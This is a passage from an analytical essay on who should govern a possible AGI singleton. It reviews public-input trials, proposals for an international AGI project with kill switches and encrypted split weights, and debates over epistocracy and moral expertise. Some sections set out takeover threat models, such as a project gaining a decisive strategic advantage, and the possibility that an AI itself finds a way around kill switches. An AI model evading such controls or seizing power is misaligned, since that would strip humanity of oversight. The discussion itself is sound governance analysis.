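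Meta has gone further on individual posts, where its Oversight Board makes binding decisions. That earns L4, though the board's broader policy advice is only L1. But Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, so a high level doesn't by itself make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether participants are representative, informed and able to deliberate, whether the process can resist manipulation, and whether the authority can bind itself technically and legally. They warn against moving to a higher level with a bad process, since that could bind everyone to a bad decision.

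The ability to bind itself is the hardest of these for a singleton. A company that broke a promise to follow a public vote could face lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. A singleton could announce an L5 system and face none of them if it broke its word, so the system might turn out to have been L1 all along.

### Inputs and control

Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, argue that the trials offer democratic inputs but lack democratic control. An organization that accepts inputs has already decided which questions to ask and where the answers are welcome. In their view, investors who have put tens of billions of dollars into a company will ultimately set its agenda, whatever its corporate structure. They want the public to decide whether to build AGI at all, and governments to fund a public alternative to private development.

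The trials fit this description closely. Participants were asked how chatbots should talk and what agents should be allowed to do for their users, but not whether the company should build a more powerful model or who should command it. Even in Anthropic's experiment, where the public could suggest principles, researchers wrote 21 opening statements, decided which suggestions were relevant, and matched the number of ideas to that in the company's own constitution. These choices were sensible for a first experiment, but a ruler could use the same choices to keep unwelcome questions off the ballot. A singleton might, for instance, hold yearly votes on how to divide the stars but none on whether it should own the ships.

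Surveying more people doesn't give them control. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared people would lose their jobs to AI, but the survey gave respondents no power over whether that happened. Feedback mechanisms like collective alignment help OpenAI find out what people want, which is useful if the company wants to act on it, but OpenAI goes too far when it says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that they "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

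Divya Siddarth, who leads the Collective Intelligence Project and helped run Anthropic's experiment, makes a similar point about her own work. In *AI + Democracy* (2025), she says democracy should reconcile people's values, gather information that no central authority has, and constrain concentrated power. Public input helps with values. Her project's surveys in 70 countries found deep disagreements about relationships between humans and AI, which suggests letting different places set different policies. But input does little to constrain power, because the people giving it usually have no leverage and organizations ask for it voluntarily. She adds that constraints must be in place before anyone misuses power, since it may be too late to impose them afterwards.

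Some proposals would no longer leave the drafting to the companies. Abiri wants the public to take part directly in writing the constitutions that govern AI training, and wants rules that require developers to use them. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council. Either could raise public involvement above L1 as long as governments can still enforce a decision against a developer. If a developer became more powerful than its government, a council would have only the influence the developer chose to give it.

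The public would also have to keep using whatever control it won. Lazar and Pascal expect that if AGI is better than people at governing, people will be tempted to let it make rules, then choose which problems to work on, and eventually set society's priorities. They cite decades of experience with automation, in which people supervising machines failed to step in when it mattered. Even voters with a binding right to overrule a singleton could lose their authority over values if they stopped using that right after a few centuries of good advice.

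## Who would control the project that became a singleton

The companies that asked the public about their models' values were free to ignore the answers, but governments could still overrule the companies. Governments might lose that power if the first organization to build AGI ended up running the world, and everyone would then live under rules written for a research project.

### How a research project could become a world government

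William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that if alignment is achievable, the first project to build AGI has to decide what to align it to, and so writes the model specification. No specification covers every case, and someone has to be able to amend it. The most obvious arrangement, they argue, gives the project's governing board the final say on both the specification and its amendments. The board then controls the behavior of the AGI and of the systems the AGI goes on to build.

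The rest of the argument depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. Unless someone stopped the project in time, its lead could give it a decisive strategic advantage. The project might automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed, sabotage rival AI programs and claim the resources of space before anyone else.

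MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative. They add that the project could give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to elected leaders, but only if it chose to. In the space vote, the board would own the ships, and the rest of the world would vote on the stars only if the board allowed it.

How likely one project is to become a singleton depends on how fast AI improves, how long it keeps improving at that speed, and how much the project needs outsiders. Suppose one project is a year ahead of another. If capabilities double every year, the leader's systems are twice as good. If they double every month for the whole year, the leader's are about 4,000 times as good. But if the doubling stops after three months because the project has run out of chips, the leader's are only eight times as good, and the follower can catch up. Even a huge lead is worth less to a project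 whose next data center depends on equipment from another country. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody yet knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and that the evidence doesn't rule out the extreme case.

How likely a project is to become a world government also depends on the kind of organization running it. A company is the least likely to, because its own government has far more force, can watch what it is doing and can take it over. A national project faces no stronger power at home, but other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking unless they got a copy of the model. A consortium of governments would be harder to threaten, since several of the countries that might have threatened it would be members.

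MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless prefer a consortium, because they ask which project would govern best if it became a world government. Someone who thinks the main danger is having any world government could accept every step of their argument and conclude that AGI should stay with companies that governments can still overpower.

The note is compatible with that conclusion, because its recommendations are "weakly held" and it claims only that the world-government scenario makes each of them more attractive than it would otherwise be. Government control, for instance, might concentrate power further, because governments face fewer checks than companies do.

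### Governments in charge, for now

MacAskill and Hadshar want governments to lead because corporate boards weren't designed to exercise political power. By default, the chief executive or the company's board and shareholders would control a private AGI. The chief executive might outwit the board and shareholders, or stop obeying them once the AGI was running. Even if the shareholders kept control, it would probably be in the hands of a small fraction of society.

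Democracy, by contrast, has a record of governing political power. One reader of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the discussion-forum version of MacAskill and Hadshar's note, replied that this record doesn't include officials with a chance to seize so much power so quickly. AI could help a head of state carry out a coup, which supports the reader's point.

A government might be able to take control of frontier AI development without nationalizing anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that, on a literal reading, the Defense Production Act lets the US president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. A president could use it to take so much computing power that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether this would work in practice, especially without approval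 from Congress or the courts. If it worked without their approval, the president alone could choose who founded the singleton.

Putting several governments in charge should make it harder for any one of them to turn the project into a dictatorship. Miotti and Wasil had already proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in *Taking control* (2023) to bring advanced AI under democratic oversight. MacAskill and Hadshar add a deliberately simple calculation. Suppose each leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses, and making the project autocratic takes four such leaders. The chance that all four have these impulses is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%.

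The multiplication assumes that countries end up with bad leaders independently, but allied democracies go through the same recessions, wars and political fashions. If there were a 5% chance of a wave that brought authoritarians to power in all four countries at once, the risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times the multiplied figure.

The arrangement would also be temporary, because designing a world government is very hard and people could do it better after more thought, with help from AGI. The precedent is Intelsat, an international organization that countries founded to own a global satellite network, and the subject of Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat too began under an interim agreement, which its members could renegotiate safely because nobody can conquer the world with communications satellites. But after AGI, the country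 that gained most from the interim rules might be strong enough to refuse to replace them.

### Leaving most of humanity out

MacAskill and Hadshar would limit control to a coalition of democracies. They think the most likely members are the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together these countries have roughly 750 million people, or about 9% of humanity.

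One practical reason for preferring a coalition to a global democracy is that a global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power, and if other countries pushed for that, it might build AGI alone. This is a good argument about what the United States might accept, but it gives the 91% of people outside the coalition no reason to think that the coalition has a right to rule them.

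Another reason is that widening the coalition would add little. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only one more. MacAskill and Hadshar want representation to bring in a variety of moral views, because variety makes compromise possible and makes it more likely that at least some of the people in charge are thoughtful.

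Variety probably has diminishing returns, since the millionth person in an electorate rarely holds a view that nobody else holds. But counting in orders of magnitude oddly implies that replacing a dictator with a junta of ten would be worth about as much as giving a say to the 7 billion people outside the coalition.

The exclusion also falls unevenly across religions, since Hindus and Muslims number about 3 billion worldwide but are small minorities in all eight countries. A handful of governments would cast the votes in the project, so their hundreds of millions of citizens would have a say only as long as those governments obeyed them.

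MacAskill and Hadshar also note that neither arrangement represents future people, animals and digital minds, who make up most of the beings who matter morally. But a Nigerian alive today could vote if the rules allowed it, unlike someone born in the year 3000. People may also be owed a vote because the decision will govern them, whether or not their opinions are unusual.

The most controversial reason is that a global electorate might be worse at protecting democracy. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strongman or the army, compared with 31% in the likely member countries.

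*Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?*, from Pew Research Center, which published the survey, reports a much lower median of 31% across the 24 countries, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The two numbers can both be right, because the median reflects the middle of the ranking, while the 64% probably weights countries by population, and India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24.

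Support for strongmen in the typical surveyed country is therefore no higher than in the proposed members, and the gap comes mostly from India and a few other large countries. The Independent reports support of 32% in the United States and 37% in Britain, so Sweden would have a stronger case for membership than either if attitudes were the criterion.

People can also like the idea of a strong leader without wanting to abolish elections. When Pew asked an open-ended question about how to improve democracy, no more than 1% of people in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. The survey gives some reason to worry about a world electorate that counts everyone equally, but it is a weak reason to exclude most countries.

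MacAskill and Hadshar propose giving countries outside the project large benefits from AGI and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly so that frightened governments don't steal the model or bomb the data centers. The benefits could be real, but the assurances would be as hard to trust as any singleton's promises. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, has a more demanding aim, that decisions about how to govern advanced AI should be globally legitimate as well as effective.

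### Voters that a country can manufacture

The coalition would have to decide how many votes each country gets. With one vote per country, a person in any of around 100 small countries would have at least 100 times the voting power of a person in the United States. If each person got one vote instead, a country could gain power by increasing its population, most quickly by creating digital citizens, but also by using artificial wombs and robots that raise children.

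Suppose a country of 100 million doubles its number of voters every year, and a country of 300 million stays the same size.

| Year | Voters in the growing country | Its share under one person, one vote | Its share under fixed weights | Votes per person in the other country, relative to the growing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| 1 | 200 million | 40% | 25% | 2 |
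| 2 | 400 million | 57% | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 3.2 billion | 91% | 25% | 32 |
| 10 | 102.4 billion | 99.7% | 25% | 1,024 |

The last column applies to fixed weights. Under one person, one vote, the smaller country takes control in the second year, and the larger one can prevent this only by joining the race to add citizens. Fixed weights end that race, which is why MacAskill and Hadshar favor them. But by year 10, one citizen of the larger country counts for as much as 1,024 citizens of the smaller one, even if the smaller country's new citizens are real people with interests of their own. MacAskill and Hadshar admit this tension and see it as another reason to make the first arrangement temporary.

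A compromise would limit how fast each country's weight could change with its population. If the official count could grow by at most 2% a year, the country of 100 million would need 56 years to pass 300 million. Its rivals would have time to respond, but most of its new citizens would go uncounted for a long time.

None of this addresses the same race inside a country. One forum reader pointed out that the faction whose population grew fastest could take over a democracy. If a faction with 1% of a country's voters doubled every year, it would outnumber the rest within seven years and control the country's entire fixed share of the project's votes. The reader added that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their own compatriots, so a single movement might capture several member countries. The members would then lose the independence that the 0.16% calculation relies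 on. The reader would rather design global governance to survive many failures at once than look for the right board to put at the center.

### The votes in a draft treaty

MacAskill turned these ideas into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), but warned that many of the specifics are surely wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. He calls this membership unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions.

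Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders would hold 15% between them, and countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would share 10%. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes.

Most decisions would require a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including those about the limits on the model specification, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Those limits should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person.

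This changes the earlier calculation about autocratic leaders. For an ordinary decision, only one leader has to go along, so the risk is 20%, not 0.16%. For a major decision, at least six have to, which is much safer. However, the treaty text at the end of the proposal mentions only the two-thirds share of votes, not the second requirement. If companies bought the whole 23% and nobody received the votes that would have come with it, the American 52% would become about 68% of the remaining votes. Under that text, the US government could then rewrite the constraints on the AI by itself.

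The United States could also block any major decision, because everyone else together would hold at most 48%. Major decisions include enforcing and amending the treaty, so the other members could not punish the United States for breaking the rules or change the rules without its consent.

The physical safeguards protect the other members more than the votes do. Half of the project's computing power would sit outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt each model and divide it into pieces, so that nobody could use it without two-thirds of the founders. In the obedience model, a kill switch gives the weaker members some cooperation to withhold, but only until someone, or the AI itself, finds a way around the switch.

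MacAskill thinks the United States might accept the treaty because it would share the costs, secure its supply of chips and keep control of most decisions. The other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. He suggests that these threats need not be very credible, since the United States would concede so little. Such small concessions make the treaty easier to sign, but they also limit how much it can protect anyone from the United States.

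The members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Five years could be a long time, because in the fastest scenario MacAskill considers, the economy doubles every year. It would be 32 times larger by the deadline, and the country with the most votes would have had first say over how to use that growth.

Other designs have different drawbacks. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* concedes that no structure can fully achieve democratic oversight, national security, fair sharing of benefits and everything else people want from AGI governance. Its title suggests spreading ownership through investment, which could include people from many more countries than MacAskill's list does, but those with more money to invest would own more of the project.

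### A month to write the rules

Governments could reach an agreement before the coalition's charter. In Forethought's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), MacAskill proposes that they negotiate just before any project gets too far ahead. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks and economic indicators to judge when an intelligence explosion was beginning, and would announce it. The United States would have promised in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month at that point and host a convention. Any country that also verifiably paused could send delegates.

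The timing is the best part of the idea. The panel could act early enough that other countries can still make threats that matter, such as refusing to supply equipment, but late enough that politicians can see what is coming and use AI to help them deliberate.

The delegates would draft treaties on many subjects, including further AI development, new weapons, the resources of space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. A month is very little time for this, but officials could do most of the drafting beforehand, as often happens with national constitutions, and the convention could extend the pause. It could also put off some decisions. For instance, a temporary ban on claiming star systems would keep both plans in the space vote available.

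MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still have the final say, as it did over most of the UN Charter. One objection is that the treaties would lose their force soon afterwards, once the United States no longer had to respect anyone. He replies that it might keep its word anyway, and that the treaties could contain guarantees, such as a requirement that all further AI development go through an international collaboration. The second reply is better, but only if the collaboration gives other countries control over the machines before the American lead becomes decisive.

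The plan also depends on how fast the explosion happens. If it took days or weeks, it could be well under way before the delegates met. MacAskill thinks this very unlikely and expects it to take months or a few years. One reader had the opposite worry, that AI might pass the benchmarks without any explosion, or that everyone might wait for a dramatic moment while gradual dangers built up. The same reader thought that some countries might promise a lot because they expected never to have to keep their promises, which would be hard to enforce.

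### Viatopia

A convention needs some idea of what its treaties are for. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for a state he calls viatopia, from which society can steer itself toward a nearly ideal future, even though nobody yet knows what that future is. Similarly, lost hikers may not know which way to go, but they know that climbing to higher ground will help them find out.

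He contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. Many past utopias look horrible to us now, and ours would probably look the same to our descendants. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together. Someone following that approach may not be able to say, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to allow time to think.

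MacAskill describes viatopia using John Rawls's notion of primary goods, which are things people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Viatopia would also need open options, people who reflect on their values, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and enough stability to keep all this from being overthrown.

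In the space vote, viatopia is a reason to choose something like the reserve, because equal shares would be hard to take back. But the reserve keeps options open only if the public can later end it. MacAskill calls his list provisional, and it doesn't settle who decides when two items conflict, as stability and open options often will.

A ruling board could claim that an election would knock society off course, and citizens would struggle to disprove this when nobody knows where society is meant to end up. MacAskill wants decision-making that helps people realize what they value, but that could mean either binding votes or a machine that predicts their wishes. For voters to keep authority over values, any effort to keep society stable must also protect their power to overrule the board.

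### Who decides now

The first step in MacAskill and Hadshar's argument has already happened, because the leading AI companies write the specifications for their own models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the order of authority in the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI published in October 2026. OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. OpenAI has surveyed the public about the document, but elected officials have no place in the order.

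OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes limits relevant to seizing power. It rules out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that these red lines didn't change in 2026 and that the Spec remains the only source of top-level instructions. So no user or developer can switch the limits off, but OpenAI could, because it writes the Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

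The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is more explicit. It tells Claude never to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the person is gaining power through a fair process such as an election, remains subject to courts and other checks, and is acting openly. Claude is meant to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire. But Anthropic can amend the constitution and train a new model on it, and neither its shareholders nor the trust that elects most of its board answers to voters.

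The two companies differ on how far a model should judge such things for itself. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. A model that sticks to the chain of command is less likely to overrule a legitimate government on its own initiative, but it offers less protection if the people at the top of the chain are seizing power.

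Governments have so far left most of the oversight to AI companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Each company that signed the accord promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors to oversee the process. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. An elected president signed it, but company directors receive the auditors' reports. At the signing, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and predicted that there would probably be no second place. That is close to the premise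 of MacAskill and Hadshar's argument.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants binding rules for frontier AI companies. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside each company, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The proposals most relevant to elected oversight, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would let regulators block a model's training, release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei presents such steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

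This would give an elected government a real veto over the most dangerous projects, but only one government would hold it, and none of the five principles specifies who may command a system that passes the tests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

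Some members of Congress would go further than Amodei. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill would require companies to maintain ways to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to ban superintelligence permanently, and their definition covers any AI capable of dominating humans, including by overthrowing the US government. Only the ban would have elected officials decide whether a potential singleton gets built at all, a question the companies never asked the public in their surveys.

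American voters seem to want something like this. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin reports that four in five want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. In November 2026, voters gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably find the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. So even with working elections and no singleton, a large majority of the public could go without the rules it wants until the next presidential election. If someone built AGI before then, its charter would be the one the companies wrote and the president accepted.

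## Who has expertise on values for a transformed future

A few AI companies are writing rules that may one day govern everyone, and most of the people who would live under them know little about AI. One option is to leave such decisions to people who know more. In the space vote, that would mean adopting whichever plan the panel of astronomers, economists and historians recommended, though the panel's knowledge might cover only part of what the vote is about.

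### Facts, means and ends

Astronomers can estimate how much energy a star system will yield. This is expertise about facts, as is predicting what technology will be able to do. An economist who expects a property court to prevent wars over the stars is claiming expertise about means, or which institutions produce which results. Someone who says that future generations matter as much as the living is making a claim about ends, or what is worth wanting. Experts could be right about all the facts and means and still be wrong about ends.

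People can build a track record on factual questions by making dated predictions with probabilities. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

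A track record on means is harder to build. Countries don't adopt institutions at random, and the effects can take decades to appear, so an adviser who was right may just have been lucky. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. These professionals did little better than well-informed amateurs and worse than simple statistical rules.

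There has never been a world government, so nobody has a direct track record with one. Goldstein and Salib start from the "null hypothesis" that today's markets and democracies may already provide most of the answers for governing the far future. These institutions do have a track record, but all of it comes from a world of rival states.

It isn't clear what a track record on ends would look like. One test is whether someone reached conclusions that most people came to accept much later. Jeremy Bentham argued against punishing homosexuality in about 1785, while Kant wrote in 1797 that all women were "passive citizens" who could not vote. Bentham does better on this test, but the test assumes that our present values are correct, so people who shared any mistakes we make would also score well.

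Another test is whether people who take someone's advice are later glad they did. This can work for a friend's advice, but not for a decision like how to divide the galaxy, which nobody can make several times and compare. A weaker test is whether someone's judgments stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Failing it would be a bad sign, though passing wouldn't prove that the person was wise.

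### From enlightened despots to transhumanists

Hughes, who thinks CEV revives enlightened despotism, traces both democracy and rule by the wise to the Enlightenment. Voltaire said he would rather obey one lion than two hundred rats of his own species. Spinoza thought superstition and fear, not reason, guided the masses. Reformers also had a practical motive, since a king was easier to convert than millions of peasants, and they expected the peasants to come around once he had reorganized society.

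Some monarchs went along with this. Joseph II of Austria abolished serfdom and restricted the power of the Catholic Church. Napoleon later founded schools and promoted people on merit. But Europeans used the same reasoning to excuse colonialism as a period of tutelage for supposedly less advanced peoples.

Hughes finds a similar distrust of voters among transhumanists and the writers who influenced them. In H. G. Wells's *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), a technocratic world government takes over after a devastating war. It stamps out religion and promotes science for about a century, until people overthrow it and the state withers away. The story can end happily because the dictatorship's subjects are still able to remove it, which a singleton's subjects could not do.

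Among living transhumanists, Max More hoped that people who overcame their biological limits could also improve on "monkey politics". Yudkowsky thought it would be vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to bring about global political change. Michael Anissimov argued that power corrupts humans because evolution rewarded leaders who favored their allies and punished their enemies, so a machine without selfish motives could be immune. His argument is a reasonable answer to the fear of a selfish machine, but an unselfish machine can still be wrong about which goals to pursue.

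In 2005 and 2007, the World Transhumanist Association asked its members whether multi-party democracies with civil liberties were the best of the existing political orders. A third of respondents did not say yes, although the question was easy to agree with because its wording left open the possibility that people might invent something better. Still, some of that third may have been undecided, and others wanted less government of any kind, as More did. Hughes describes most transhumanists as staunch defenders of individual rights, and hopes that better-informed citizens with AI assistants will strengthen democracy.

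Charles Rubin replied in The New Atlantis that Hughes had misread the history. Liberals living under despots praised the enlightened ones because only despots had the power to reform anything, and the despots' reforms then made despotism harder to sustain. Rubin thinks rule by a superintelligence would be different because it would be universal and permanent by design. This is the best reason not to treat Joseph II as a precedent for a singleton. The people an enlightened king educated could later demand a share of his power, but a singleton could educate its subjects just as well without ever having to share power with them.

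A reviewer in *Reason* accused Hughes of the opposite fault, "fetishizing democratic decision-making". Many choices, such as whether to enhance one's own memory, need neither a vote nor a panel of experts, but people can't each decide separately whether to leave the stars untouched.

### Brennan's case for epistocracy

The philosopher Jason Brennan makes the best-known modern case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He begins with a jury that convicts someone without listening to the evidence, or because it dislikes the defendant's race. The defendant has a strong complaint, because the state will use force to carry out a careless decision. Brennan argues that voters also impose high-stakes decisions on people by force, so everyone has a right to a competent electorate.

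Most voters have little reason to become competent, because one vote almost never changes the result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012) estimated that the average American voter in 2008 had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidential election. In a worldwide vote, the chance would usually be much smaller. Voters in a world republic might therefore be even less informed than voters in countries are now.

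Brennan discusses several remedies. A government could give extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge, or let a council of experts veto bad laws. It could hold a lottery and train the winners before they vote. It could also estimate statistically how people would vote if they knew more, as Ahlstrom-Vij did with British voters.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. He argues that power over people needs a justification that no reasonable point of view would reject, and that reasonable people disagree about who is wise. For example, a devout Catholic, a Marxist and a free-market economist would each choose a different panel of experts to decide how to divide up the stars.

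Estlund also warns that people who pass a knowledge test may share biases that come with their class, race or sex. These biases may not have been noticed yet, and they could do more harm than the extra knowledge does good. A panel of astronomers, for instance, might overrate plans that involve a lot of astronomy.

Brennan answers that his argument doesn't need the step Estlund rejects. He claims only that incompetence takes away whatever right a person had to rule over others, not that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. This partly avoids the expert/boss fallacy. But after the least informed people lose their votes, the remaining voters still rule over them. Someone also has to write the test that decides who votes, and if a singleton wrote it, the singleton could choose its own electorate.

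Brennan would begin with small trials and expand them only if they worked. Some countries could run these trials while others stayed democratic for comparison. A singleton could also run them if it let its provinces govern themselves differently, but if it changed the rules everywhere at once, people would have no comparison to show them what they had lost.

The bigger problem is that Brennan's tests cover facts and some social science. A person's score wouldn't show whether they care about people a thousand years from now or only about those alive today. The case for epistocracy is therefore weakest on the question of which values should shape the future.

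One compromise is to let voters choose the ends and experts choose the means, as the philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed for ordinary democracies. This would work well if people could keep the two apart. But suppose the panel reports that equal shares carry a 10% risk of war. Whether that risk is worth taking is a question about ends, because it depends on how bad war is compared with an unfair division, yet the panel could settle it by calling equal shares "unsafe".

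### Whether anyone is an expert on right and wrong

In the early twentieth century, many philosophers denied that they knew more about right and wrong than other people. Peter Singer disagreed in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that because no moral code is obviously correct, people have to gather the relevant facts, work out how these bear on their moral views, and guard against favoring themselves. Moral philosophers are practiced at spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and can work on these questions full time. Singer thought it would be surprising if they were no better than anyone else at answering moral questions.

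A common objection is that the experts disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 32% accepted or leaned toward deontology, which puts duties first. Consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, had 31%, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, had 37%. If one of these theories is correct, most of the philosophers surveyed don't favor it.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that people can test a weather forecaster by waiting to see if it rains, but have no independent way to learn whether a moral expert was right. Alison Hills argues that even when moral advice is reliable, a person who gives to charity only because an expert said to does the right thing without understanding why it is right.

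Singer claimed only that training in moral argument should help, and none of this refutes him. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested part of this claim in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave an online test to 324 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 non-academics. Each person judged a series of moral dilemmas, and the researchers varied the order.

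In one type of dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander either switches it onto a track where it will kill one person or, in other versions, pushes someone into its path. People who saw the pushing version first were more likely to judge the two actions equally bad, although the order has nothing to do with whether either action is right. The order shifted philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other groups. The same pattern appeared with dilemmas about harmful actions and omissions, and about whether bad luck makes a careless person more blameworthy.

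They then asked about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. The order of the earlier dilemmas substantially affected which principles the philosophers endorsed. The philosophers may have chosen principles to fit judgments that the order had already influenced.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording by adapting a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. In the original 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants chose the certain program when told that 200 people would be saved. Only 22% chose it when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome.

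This kind of wording swayed philosophers as much as other academics. Making people wait and think about other ways to describe the case didn't reduce the effect, and those who claimed expertise on the issue were no less affected.

These are quick reactions to puzzles, however, and Singer's case is about careful argument. A philosopher may spend years on a problem while rivals look for mistakes, and no short experiment tests that. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, 2022) tested five biases and found that expert ethicists did slightly better than laypeople on some of them. The evidence is a good reason not to trust philosophers' moral instincts much more than other people's, but it is weaker evidence about their arguments. It also suggests that a singleton could influence a panel of philosophers by choosing the order and wording of their briefing.

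Knowing what is right also doesn't guarantee doing it. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But there was no clear difference between the two groups in how many had eaten meat at their last evening meal. So even if the panel knew what was worth wanting, voters would still need some assurance that it would act on that knowledge.

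### When a crowd beats an expert

Condorcet's jury theorem gives defenders of democracy an answer to epistocracy that doesn't depend on fairness. The theorem shows that a large group of barely competent people can be right more often than one very good expert.

Take again 1,001 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time. The majority is right if at least 501 of them are, and the chance of that is

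P = Σ C(1001, k) × 0.55<sup>k</sup> × 0.45<sup>1001 − k</sup>, added up for every k from 501 to 1,001

Here C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. On average about 551 are right, with a standard deviation of √(1001 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 16. The majority is wrong only if that number falls roughly 50 or more below average, which is over three standard deviations. The majority is therefore right about 99.9% of the time, much more often than an expert who is right 90% of the time.

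If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time, and the expert is the better guide. If voters' accuracy falls to 45%, the majority is right less than once in a thousand votes. A small change in voters' accuracy can therefore reverse the case for trusting them.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose the 1,001 voters get all their opinions from 11 newspapers, with 91 readers each, and each newspaper is right 55% of the time. There are effectively only 11 votes, and the majority is right about 63% of the time. Adding readers to each newspaper wouldn't raise that figure.

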